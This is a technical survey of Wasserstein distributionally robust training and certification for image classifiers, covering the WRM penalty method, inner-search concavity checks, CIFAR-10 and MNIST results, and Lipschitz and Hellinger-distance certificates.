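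$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2K^2h}{\mu}+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8M\Delta}{T}}.$$

Here $F$ is the average surrogate, $T$ the number of updates, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the gradient from a random example, $\Delta$ the gap between the starting value of $F$ and its minimum, and $M$ a bound on how fast the gradient of $F$ changes. More updates shrink the second term but not the first, so only a better inner search can reduce the error from inexact inner steps. Both terms grow as $\gamma$ approaches the threshold $L/2$, because $M$ also contains a multiple of $1/\mu$.

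The theorem guarantees that training finds a point where the surrogate's gradient with respect to the weights is small, but that point may not be a good minimum. Ordinary training of a nonconvex network has the same guarantee.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, bound the damage from an inexact inner search without assuming concavity in the input, though they need a loss that is convex in the weights. The final robust loss exceeds the best possible one by at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ plus the average shortfall of the inner search. Nobody can measure this shortfall when the inner problem has many peaks.

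### The choices

With squared distance and an inner step size of $1/(2\gamma)$, the ascent takes a simple form:

$$z\ \leftarrow\ z_0+\frac{\nabla\ell(\theta;z)}{2\gamma}.$$

Each inner step cuts the distance to the peak by a factor of at least $2\gamma/L$. In the two-point example ($L=2$, $\gamma=6$), three steps move the point from 1.414 to 1.650, 1.689 and then 1.696, and the peak is at 1.697. When $\gamma$ is twice the threshold, 15 steps leave less than 0.01% of the starting distance, but when it is 10% above the threshold, they can leave 24%. The right number of steps therefore depends on $\gamma$, and the 15 that Sinha and colleagues use are more than enough only when $\gamma$ is well above the threshold. Each step requires one more gradient computation per example.

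A larger $\gamma$ makes the inner problem easier but reduces the budget. Because $\gamma$ is a penalty per unit of squared distance, its value depends on the scale of the data: storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 requires a $\gamma$ 65,025 times smaller. A sensible procedure is to choose the radius the application needs, lower $\gamma$ until the achieved budget reaches the square of that radius, and then test whether the inner problem is concave. If the test fails, the method has no guarantee at that radius.

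Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues doubt that the concave region is useful for deep networks. Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and they cite upper bounds of around $10^6$ for AlexNet, a standard image classifier from 2012. $L$, the corresponding constant for the gradient, is usually harder to bound. A $\gamma$ large enough to guarantee concavity leaves almost no budget, so training with the penalty reduces to ordinary training.

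This seems right for a proof that covers all inputs, but it is less damaging for a small smooth network on simple images, where the curvature near the data can be far below the global bound.

In *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) ran WRM on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, at six values of $\gamma$. They tested it against PGD (projected gradient descent), the iterated attack from Mądry and colleagues' training method, and AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

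| $\gamma$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.9 | 15.3 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 86.7 | 33.9 | 32.6 |
| 0.5 | 83.7 | 40.9 | 39.8 |
| 0.25 | 79.4 | 45.4 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 71.6 | 47.5 | 45.2 |
| 0.05 | 65.0 | 46.6 | 43.4 |

In the same paper, pointwise adversarial training reached 86.4% clean accuracy and 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, so at equal clean accuracy WRM was about 10 points lower under AutoAttack. Some of this gap may come from the transport cost, because WRM normally uses one based on Euclidean distance, while these attacks limit the largest change to any pixel.

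Squared Euclidean distance is a practical penalty because subtracting it adds downward curvature in every direction. Subtracting the squared largest pixel change does not, because changing other pixels by less than that maximum adds nothing to the penalty. The loss keeps its own curvature in those directions, so the concavity argument fails, and Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this penalty. The Euclidean penalty also suits an adversary who concentrates on the most influential pixels, which they consider the more reasonable threat in most settings.

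The theory holds for smooth activations such as ELUs or sigmoids, but not for ReLUs. The NP-hardness result for ReLUs concerns the worst case, so gradient ascent may still find good perturbations for a particular ReLU network, but there is no proof that it has.

### Checking concavity on the data

The second-derivative check that Sinha and colleagues suggest compares the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives with $2\gamma$. For an image of 10,000 pixels that matrix has $10^8$ entries, but power iteration can find the eigenvalue using only matrix-vector products. Running the check at the recorded image, at a few points on the way to $\hat z$, and at $\hat z$ itself covers more of the path than running it at the recorded image alone.

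The inner steps give a test that takes less computation. With step size $1/(2\gamma)$, each step is shorter than the last if the loss gradient changes by less than $2\gamma$ per unit of distance. If a step is longer than the one before it, this smoothness condition fails somewhere between the endpoints of the earlier step. Another test is to start the ascent from several random points near $z_0$. A strongly concave function has only one peak, so every run must end there.

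None of these checks proves concavity everywhere. The eigenvalue check is also misleading for ReLU networks, because they bend only at boundaries that data points almost never lie exactly on. The second derivatives at the data therefore miss the bends, and a network with many peaks can pass the check.

### The 2018 experiments

Sinha and colleagues first tested WRM on synthetic points in the plane, drawn from a standard normal distribution and labelled by whether they lie more than $\sqrt2$ from the origin. They removed points at distances between about 1.09 and 1.84 to separate the classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 4 and 2 units and used either all ReLUs or all ELUs. With $\gamma = 2$, the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network.

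The experiments compared WRM with ordinary training and with the fast gradient method, which takes a single linearized step of fixed length. That length was set to WRM's achieved radius so that both adversaries moved the data by the same average squared distance.

About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so an adversary gains most by pushing inner points out across the boundary. A robust classifier should therefore place its boundary far out, and WRM placed it farther out than either competing method did. With ELUs the boundary was symmetric around the origin, while with ReLUs it was lopsided. The ReLU result illustrates what can go wrong without the guarantee, although one toy problem can't show how often its absence matters.

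The larger test was on the digit classifier mentioned earlier, a network with three convolutional layers and ELUs trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training used 15 inner steps and a $\gamma$ of about 0.37, which left the inner problem strongly concave for 98% of the images. WRM was compared with the fast gradient method, its iterated version and PGD training, each with a fixed perturbation limit equal to the radius WRM achieved.

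Every method kept at least 99% accuracy on clean images. WRM had the lowest error under PGD attacks, whether the attack limited Euclidean distance or the largest pixel change. At a given attack penalty, the average squared distance that images moved was smallest for WRM and differed by orders of magnitude between the trained networks. Training with WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

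At half that $\gamma$, the inner problem was no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images. The guarantee weakened, and WRM's advantage shrank until the methods were hard to tell apart. In another comparison, the competing methods were trained against attacks with a limit on the largest pixel change. With a large perturbation budget in training, WRM still did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks. Sinha and colleagues call WRM a heuristic in that regime.

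Bui and colleagues obtained similar MNIST results with the 2018 architecture. With a larger network, WRM reached only 91.8% clean accuracy and 4.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 88.9% under the same attack for pointwise adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel by 0.3. Changing all 784 pixels by that much moves an image 8.4 in Euclidean distance, nearly the norm of an average digit, so the attack was far larger than those WRM was designed to resist. WRM's low clean accuracy is harder to explain by the attack's size.

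### Learning the penalty during training

Bui and colleagues wanted a distributional version of existing adversarial training methods such as TRADES, which trains for accuracy on the clean image and adds a penalty when the predictions on the clean and perturbed images diverge. WRM's loss cannot include this penalty because it depends only on the perturbed image, not the clean one. They therefore write each example as a triple $(x,x,y)$ and make the transport cost infinite for any change to the second copy of the image or the label, so the adversary can move only the first copy. The loss can then compare the model's predictions on the two copies.

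To recover the standard methods, they make the cost infinite beyond a distance of $\epsilon$ and also set the budget to $\epsilon$. The multiplier can then go to zero, as in the order-infinity result, which leaves the worst case within $\epsilon$ of each image. This gives PGD training, TRADES and a slightly altered version of MART. The theorem shows that the framework is general enough to include these methods, but not that it should improve robustness.

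Any improvement has to come from two practical changes. They replace the infinite wall at $\epsilon$ with a steep slope, and they learn the multiplier $\lambda$ (their name for $\gamma$) during training:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \lambda-\eta_\lambda\Big(\epsilon-\text{average cost over the batch}\Big).$$

This is the one-dimensional search for a target budget, run alongside the weight updates.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.5% to 44.8% for PGD training and from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES. These figures come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. On the full test set with a larger network, the gains were 0.9 and 0.6 points. They were larger for attacks stronger than the training limit. At 16/255, accuracy under the PGD attack was 9.5% for PGD training and 13.0% for the new version. Raising the fixed limit did not reproduce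 the gain, which is decent evidence that the softer boundary matters.

But Bui and colleagues also report that $\lambda$ drifted to zero whatever its starting value, because the average distance stayed below $\epsilon$. A zero multiplier does not penalize distance, so the budget did not restrain the adversary at the end of training. The method is probably best understood as an improved pointwise defence, and its $\epsilon$ should not be read as the radius of a certified ball.

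### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* avoids the multiplier $\gamma$, because a fixed value may not suit the user's intended budget. It uses the small-radius approximation, in which the worst-case loss over an order-2 ball grows with the radius at rate $\Upsilon$, the root mean square of the input-gradient norms. At a small radius $\delta$, the worst case moves each image by $\delta$ times its gradient norm divided by $\Upsilon$. If two images have gradient norms 1 and 3, then $\Upsilon=\sqrt5$, and they move $0.45\delta$ and $1.34\delta$. The mean square of these moves is $\delta^2$, the most the ball allows.

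$\Upsilon$ depends on the whole training set and changes after every weight update, so the method estimates it from a random 10% of the images and gives each batch its share of the budget. The attack uses a loss that is zero on images the network misclassifies, so the budget goes to images it still classifies correctly. The weight update uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

The experiment used five networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Each network's weights were perturbed slightly or its last layer was reinitialized, and the network was then trained for up to 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. The radius was 8/255, measured by the largest pixel change. The table lists the best fine-tuning result for each network.

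| Extra data in the original training | Clean (%) | Pointwise attack (%) | Distributional attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the 2019 TRADES network) | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| none (a 2024 network) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| real images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
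| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Distributional accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell for all five networks. Pointwise accuracy improved only for the two that had been trained without extra data. The paper suggests that the other three lost some of what they had learned because they were fine-tuned on only the original 50,000 images. Training and testing both use 20-step first-order distributional attacks, so the gains might be smaller under a stronger attack.

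### The optimal-transport methods of September 2026

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues try to improve the inner search when $\gamma$ is too small for concavity. They observe that an optimal adversary moves images no farther in total than it must to produce its distribution of perturbed images. Suppose the search sends image A to point a and image B to point b. If sending A to b and B to a is shorter in total, the swap leaves the distribution of perturbed images unchanged and lowers its transport cost, so the original assignment was not optimal.

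Plain ascent from each recorded point leads to this mistake once the data have two dimensions. In the paper's example with $\gamma=3$, ascent takes $(-1,1)$ to $(2.17,1.98)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96,-2.00)$. The squared distances total about 36.6, and swapping the destinations reduces this to 28.0. The excess is 4.3 per point, so the average surrogate is at least $3\times4.3\approx13$ too low.

Two remedies have been proposed. Multi-start particle ascent runs the search for a whole batch, then moves each image to any end point in the batch that gives it a higher value of loss minus penalty, and repeats. The other method trains a second network to be the worst-case map. This network is built as the gradient of a convex function, because maps of that form move the data no farther overall than needed to produce the perturbed distribution.

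Multi-start ascent is guaranteed to be near-optimal for every positive $\gamma$ as the batch grows, provided that the data distribution has positive density everywhere. For images with thousands of pixels, the required batch is presumably far too large to be practical.

The CIFAR-10 attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. The corruption column averages over 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise and blur, at five severities.

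| Training method | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | not given |
| pointwise adversarial | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 659 |
| plain ascent with a penalty | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| unconstrained network as the map | 89.46 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
| multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
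| gradient of a convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

Plain ascent, which is WRM outside its concave region, was slightly worse than pointwise adversarial training and took twice as long. The two new methods were clearly better than both, but took three times as long as plain ascent. They also beat the other robust methods on two newer test sets collected to resemble CIFAR-10. Ordinary training beat all the robust methods on those sets, with 87.12% on CIFAR-10.1 against 82.56% for the convex-network map.

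Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues credit the improvement to less wasted transport, and the two methods with the least waste were the most robust. But the method with the most waste, a sampling approach, reached 50.37% under AutoAttack and beat plain ascent, which wasted about a seventh as much. Other differences between the methods may therefore explain part of the result.

They also trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, with an adversary that altered the pole's mass and length. Each controller ran 1,000 trials of up to 1,000 time steps. The convex-network map gave the longest average balancing time in every variant, and multi-start ascent came second. The gains were largest with a heavy pole, a short pole or strong gravity, all outside the training range. With only two uncertain parameters, a good search is much easier here than in pixel space.

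Better search strengthens the training adversary, but the value it finds is still a lower bound on the surrogate, and a certificate needs an upper bound.

### Signs of failure

The most useful check is to freeze the network and recompute the average surrogate with more inner steps, say 15, 30 and 60, and from several starting points. In the concave region the value levels off quickly. If it keeps rising, the search stopped short of the maximum during training, and the network trained against a weaker adversary than $\gamma$ implies. More steps may fix this if $\gamma$ is only just above the threshold for concavity. If different starting points lead to different values, the inner problem has several local maxima, and the options are to increase $\gamma$, use a smoother network or give up the guarantee.

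The achieved budget $\hat\rho(\gamma)$ can also collapse during training, so it is worth logging every epoch. A fall has several possible causes.

- The network has become flatter around the data. This is the aim of the method, and Sinha and colleagues take a small achieved budget as a sign of stability.
- $\gamma$ is so large that no move pays, and the run is ordinary training at several times the cost.
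- The loss has saturated. A very confident classifier has almost no gradient at the recorded image, so ascent never leaves it, even if a costly error lies a short distance away.

The first two cases can be distinguished by comparing the network's worst-case loss with that of an ordinarily trained network at the same fixed budget. A network that has become flatter should have a clearly lower loss. Random starting points reveal saturation. In every case, the certificate is now tightest at a smaller radius than planned.

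Lost clean accuracy is the easiest sign to see and the hardest to interpret, because some loss normally comes with robustness. In the CIFAR-10 sweep, lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.25 reduced clean accuracy by 7.3 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 11 points, which some users would accept. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced clean accuracy by another 6.6 points, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell too. Once both fall, lowering $\gamma$ further has no benefit.

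## Computing a certificate for a stated radius

A certificate is a statement such as "the average loss is at most 0.2 under every distribution within radius 0.5 of the data". The computation takes place after training, with the weights fixed. It needs $n$ held-out examples and a loss between 0 and a known maximum $M$. It has five steps.

1. Choose $\gamma$ on separate data, so that the achieved budget comes out near $\rho=\epsilon^2$.
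2. For each held-out example $z_i$, run the inner search to find $T_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$, and record the surrogate $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$, which is the loss there minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost.
3. Average the $n$ surrogates.
4. Add $\gamma\rho$.
5. Add a sampling term for the difference between the $n$ examples and the distribution they came from.

Squared error and cross-entropy are unbounded, so the certificate has to cover a capped loss, $\min(\ell,M)$. The search can still use the uncapped loss if each surrogate value is then capped at $M$, because the capped value is never below the surrogate of the capped loss.

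### The theorem and its sampling term

The theorem of Sinha and colleagues assumes independent examples and a loss whose absolute value never exceeds $M$, whatever the parameters and the example. For any $t>0$, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the $n$ examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

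holds for all $\theta$, $\rho\ge0$ and $\gamma\ge0$ at once. The ball on the left surrounds the unknown distribution $P_0$, while everything on the right comes from the sample. The theorem does not require a smooth loss. Smoothness matters for step 2, because without it nobody may be able to compute the surrogate.

The sampling term $\epsilon_n(t)$ has two parts. One is a constant times $M\sqrt{t/n}$ and accounts for random variation in the sample. The other grows with the covering number of the model class, which is the number of loss functions needed so that every loss function in the class is close to at least one of them. For a class with $d$ weights, this part grows like $\sqrt{d/n}$. With a million weights and 60,000 images, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4 before any constants, so the bound is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Sinha and colleagues warn that the population bound may be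 too large for security-critical use because it depends on covering numbers and dimension.

The second part is the price of a bound that holds for every $\theta$ at once, and therefore also for weights fitted to the same data. A finished network and fresh data don't need it. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, so does the surrogate, and the held-out average is a mean of independent bounded numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for such means, then replaces $\epsilon_n(t)$ with

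$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

at confidence $1-\delta$. For $M=1$, 10,000 examples and 99% confidence, this is 0.015. Trying 20 values of $\gamma$ on the same held-out data and keeping the best one replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(20/\delta)$, which raises the term to 0.020.

Independence is the harder condition to meet with camera data. Ten thousand frames from 50 drives amount to far fewer than 10,000 independent examples. If each drive counts as one example, whose value is the average surrogate over its frames, then $n=50$ and the term is 0.21.

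### One penalty gives a bound at every radius

The budget $\rho$ appears only in the term $\gamma\rho$, so one pass over the data gives a bound for every radius. This bound is linear in $\rho$ with slope $\gamma$. The true worst-case loss is concave in $\rho$, and the line touches it at the achieved budget and lies above it elsewhere.

In the two-point example, where the loss is $z^2$ and the average loss is 1, the worst-case loss at radius $\epsilon$ is $(1+\epsilon)^2$. With penalty $\gamma=6$, the average surrogate is 1.2, so the bound is $1.2+6\rho$. The table also gives the bounds for two smaller penalties.

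| Radius | Budget $\rho$ | True worst case | Bound at $\gamma=6$ | Bound at $\gamma=3$ | Bound at $\gamma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 1.69 | 1.74 | 1.77 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.70 | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7.20 | 4.50 | 4.00 |

At $\gamma=6$ the bound is exact at radius 0.2 and 3% too high at radius 0.3. It is 20% too high at radius 0, where there is no shift, and nearly double the true value at radius 1. The lowest bound in each row is also valid, so a few values of $\gamma$ are enough to approximate the curve closely.

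The achieved budget is an estimate from a sample. Sinha and colleagues prove that, for smooth losses and bounded inputs, its value on the training data approaches its population value at the rate $\sqrt{d/n}$. The certificate doesn't depend on this result, since it holds for any $\rho$ the user states. An error in the achieved budget only shifts the radius at which the bound is tightest.

### A test sample, a population and a plotted curve

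Three different claims go by the name of certificate. The weakest concerns the test sample alone. Duality applies to any reference distribution, including the list of test examples, so

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \sup_{z:\,c(z,z_i)\le\rho}\ell(\theta;z)\ \le\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_{\text{test}})\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

This certificate needs no sampling term or confidence level. It bounds the loss anyone can cause by altering these particular images, whether the alterations are limited per image or on average. Sinha and colleagues offer it as the alternative when the population bound is too large. But it does not cover new images from the same road, because a label-preserving cost excludes any offset that is not in the sample.

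The population claim covers those images, but it includes the sampling term and has a small probability of being false as a whole. A safety case for a deployed vehicle needs the population claim.

The third version, plotted in the 2018 figures, is $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate, without the sampling term $\epsilon_n(t)$. Sinha and colleagues compared it with the worst-case loss they computed on test data, for the synthetic points and for MNIST. In both, the curve lay above the test loss, and they describe it as almost tight near the achieved budget. This is decent evidence that the surrogate carries over from training to test data on these two problems, but it's an observation about one test set. Adding the sampling term that the theorem requires might push the curve above the plotted range.

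The appendix repeats the MNIST plot at half the penalty, where the inner problem is no longer strongly concave for over 10% of the images. Both curves in that plot, the certificate and the test loss, rely on gradient search, so both may be too low.

### When the inner search stops too low

If the search stops at a local maximum below the global one, it underestimates the surrogate. This error always makes the network look more robust than the exact surrogate would, and the computed value may no longer be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

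In the glare example, gradient ascent gives an invalid certificate that is less than half the true worst-case failure probability. The images have glare 0, 10 and 20, the estimator fails at glare 23 and above, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. At a budget of 3, the worst-case failure probability is 1/3. With $\gamma=0.05$, the glare-20 image has a surrogate of $1-0.45=0.55$, because it can reach failure at a transport cost of 9, and the other two images have surrogates of 0. The bound is $0.55/3+0.15=1/3$, which is exact. But the loss is flat around all three images, so gradient ascent never moves them. It returns three surrogates of 0, which give a bound of 0.15.

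If the penalized loss is strongly concave, a search that stops early can be corrected by adding a bound on the remaining gap. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of the penalized loss at the stopping point, and let $\mu=2\gamma-L$ be the concavity constant, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of the loss changes. The true maximum is at most $g^2/(2\mu)$ above the value at the stopping point. In the two-point example with $\gamma=6$, one step from 1.414 leads to 1.650, where the penalized loss is 2.389. There $g=0.471$ and $\mu=10$, so the correction is 0.011 and the corrected surrogate is 2.400, the exact value.

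This correction requires a proven $L$, but concavity doesn't have to hold everywhere. When the loss lies between 0 and $M$, a move can raise it by at most $M$, so no example gains from moving farther than $\sqrt{M/\gamma}$. For the MNIST penalty of about 0.37 and $M=1$, this distance is 1.64, compared with an average image norm of 9.21. A bound on $L$ within this distance of each image is enough.

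Sinha and colleagues also give a formula that computes a global $L$ from the weights. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, apply it to fully connected ELU networks with the Jensen-Shannon loss, a classification loss that never exceeds 1. Let $\alpha_j$ be the product of the norms of the first $j$ weight matrices, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. For $k$ layers,

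$$L=0.315\,\alpha_k(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_k)+\tfrac12\alpha_k^2.$$

With three layers and norms of 1, $L$ is 1.4. Raising the norms to 2 increases $L$ to 67 for three layers and about 4,600 for six. The smallest penalty $\gamma$ with a proof of concavity is $L/2$. With that penalty and norms of 2, the term $\gamma\rho$ alone reaches 1, the highest possible loss, at a radius of 0.17 for three layers and 0.02 for six.

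The 2018 MNIST certificate did not use a proven $L$, and the surrogates may be too low by an unknown amount for the 2% of training images without strong concavity. One repair is to set every doubtful surrogate to $M$, its highest possible value. If 2% of held-out images are also in doubt and $M=1$, this adds at most 0.02 to the certificate, which is tolerable in a bound of 0.3 but large compared with the network's clean error rate of under 1%. At half the penalty, more than 10% of the images are in doubt, and the repair may add 0.1 or more. At the original penalty, strong concavity for the other 98% of training images is also unproven if it rests on the approximate second-derivative check.

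A lemma from Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, allows a finer repair. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, then for squared distance

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)\le\ell(\theta;z_0)+\frac{G^2}{4\gamma}.$$

This holds without any search or smoothness, so each doubtful image can take the smaller of this value and $M$.

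### Lipschitz certificates

Applying the slope bound to every image and then choosing the best $\gamma$ gives the average loss plus $G\epsilon$, which is the Lipschitz certificate from the order-1 ball. Kuhn and colleagues prove in the 2019 tutorial that the same bound holds for a ball of any order, since the order-1 ball contains the others. The bound works for ReLU networks and equals the average loss at radius 0.

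This certificate can be loose because $G$ must bound the slope everywhere. If $z$ in the two-point example can range from $-2$ to 2, the slope of $z^2$ reaches 4, and the certificate at radius 0.2 is 1.8, while the true worst case is 1.44. For the three-layer network above with norms of 2, the product of the norms gives $G\approx2.5$, and the bound reaches 1 at a radius of at most 0.4. The penalty method with a proven $L$ covers an even smaller radius, because $L$ grows with the square of the product of the norms, while $G$ grows only with the product.

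Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*, ask how much the Lipschitz bound overstates the worst case. They prove that it is exact at order 1 for convex losses. For other losses, they bound the excess using the convex envelope, the largest convex function that lies below the loss. At radius $r$ the excess is at most

$$rG-\max\{0,\ rG_{\text{env}}-\mathbb{E}[\ell-\ell_{\text{env}}]\},$$

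where $\ell_{\text{env}}$ is the envelope and $G_{\text{env}}$ its steepest slope. For a capped loss on an unbounded space, this is no help. A convex function below a bounded loss has to be constant, so $G_{\text{env}}=0$ and the whole term $rG$ remains in doubt.

In their 2024 survey, Kuhn and colleagues describe distributions that approach the order-1 worst case by moving a fraction $q$ of the mass a distance $r/q$, with $q$ shrinking towards zero. Camera images have a limited pixel range and can't move that far, which is another reason to expect slack.

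Computing the exact $G$ of a neural network is NP-hard, so Cranko and colleagues study kernel classifiers, which score an input by its similarity to stored examples. They show that sampling can approximate the constant efficiently for some of these classifiers. They also built 100 random kernel classifiers from MNIST digits and compared the Lipschitz bound with the loss under a gradient attack. The two were close, so the bound can be tight in practice for models of this kind, though deep networks are a harder case.

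### A certificate based on Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues avoid both constants by changing the distance between distributions. The Hellinger distance between distributions with densities $p$ and $q$ is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\int\big(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big)^2}.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no examples. The square roots of the densities behave like vectors of length 1, and $1-H^2$ is the cosine of the angle between them. A bound on the angle limits how far an average can change from one distribution to the other. If the loss has mean $m$ and variance $v$ under $P$ and lies between 0 and $M$, then for every $Q$ within Hellinger distance $h$, with $s=h^2(2-h^2)$,

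$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\le m+2(1-h^2)\sqrt{s\,v}+s\Big(M-m-\frac{v}{M-m}\Big),$$

provided that $h$ is not too large. The formula never refers to the network, only to its losses. A classifier with a 1% error rate has at most 5.7% error under any distribution within $h=0.1$.

For a finite sample, Weber and colleagues add standard concentration bounds for $m$ and $v$. They computed certificates at 99% confidence for EfficientNet-B7 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest dataset they list for a Wasserstein certificate is MNIST. They also tested changes in class frequencies, which a label-preserving Wasserstein ball excludes. They drew 100,000 random changes for CIFAR-10 and for a set of text reviews, and the measured losses stayed within the certified limits.

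A direct comparison used two classes of points in the plane, each normally distributed around its own centre, and shifted all points by the same vector $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance is then $\|\delta\|$ and the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1-e^{-\|\delta\|^2/8}}$, so all the certificates can be plotted on one axis. The models were small ELU networks of varying width and depth. Every bound approached the true loss as the shift shrank to zero. As the shift grew, the bound of Sinha and colleagues soon became vacuous. Both it and the Lipschitz bound were looser for larger networks, while the Hellinger bound hardly depended on the network.

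Two details of the comparison favour the Hellinger bound. Weber and colleagues require $\gamma\ge L$ with the full squared distance, where $L/2$ would do, so the Wasserstein bound may be looser than necessary. More importantly, the points have a standard deviation of 1, so the old and new distributions still largely overlap after a shift of 0.5, and their Hellinger distance is only 0.18. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the same shift would give a Hellinger distance of 0.98, and the Hellinger certificate would be worthless. Camera images fill only a thin part of pixel space, so a uniform haze or a dead pixel probably moves nearly all of them outside the old distribution.

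The Hellinger certificate covers cases where a minority of the data is new. If 10% of the images come from new conditions, the Hellinger distance is 0.23. For the classifier with 1% error, the bound is then 16.8%, while the error rate would be 10.9% if the classifier got every new image wrong.

| Route | What it requires | Shifts it covers | Main source of slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Sinha and colleagues) | a proven inner maximum, usually through a smooth network | altered images, labels unchanged | the large $\gamma$ needed for a proof |
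| Lipschitz (Cranko and colleagues) | a bound on the slope of the loss everywhere | altered images, labels unchanged | steep places far from the data |
| Hellinger (Weber and colleagues) | a bounded loss, measured on a sample | changed frequencies, including those of labels, and a minority of new images | shifts that alter every image |

A user also has to estimate the size of the actual distribution shift, using the same distance as the certificate. Weber and colleagues concede that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is largely an open problem.

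### What newer statistics adds

Much of the statistical theory instead uses the Wasserstein ball around the sample as a confidence region for the true distribution $P_0$. Zeng and Lam (2021) describe this classical view in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the ball contains $P_0$ with 99% probability, the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the true loss with the same probability. The radius then only has to account for sampling error and can shrink as data accumulate.

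According to *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024), the older theory needed a radius of order $n^{-1/d}$ for data in $d$ dimensions. Newer results need only $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 images. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that at this radius, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case loss over the ball bounds the true loss for all parameters at once, apart from a higher-order remainder. The ball is far too small to contain $P_0$, so the proof has to work with the losses directly. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) cites proofs that a radius of this order is asymptotically optimal.

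These dimension-free rates are good news for training, but they don't certify a stated shift. A radius of 0.5 chosen to cover fog stays at 0.5 however many images arrive. Birrell and Shen draw the same distinction and study a fixed, small radius. If the loss lies between 0 and $M$, they show that

$$\big|V-V_n\big|<2D_n+\eta\quad\text{except with probability at most }2e^{-2\eta^2n/M^2},$$

where $V$ is the lowest worst-case loss that any parameters achieve for the true distribution, $V_n$ is the same quantity for the sample, and $D_n$ measures the complexity of the model class. For $M=1$, $\eta=0.02$ and 10,000 examples, the probability is below 0.1%. As in the 2018 theorem, the complexity term is the obstacle for large networks.

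Their result also covers soft-constraint costs, which penalize only the distance an image moves beyond a set limit, as in the method of Bui and colleagues. For classification only, it extends to adversaries that both move and reweight examples (the "OT-regularized divergences" of the title, where OT means optimal transport). The losses must be Lipschitz in the input. Because $V$ describes the best attainable model, the inequality is not a certificate for one trained network. A companion theorem shows that parameters optimal for the sample are nearly optimal for the true distribution.

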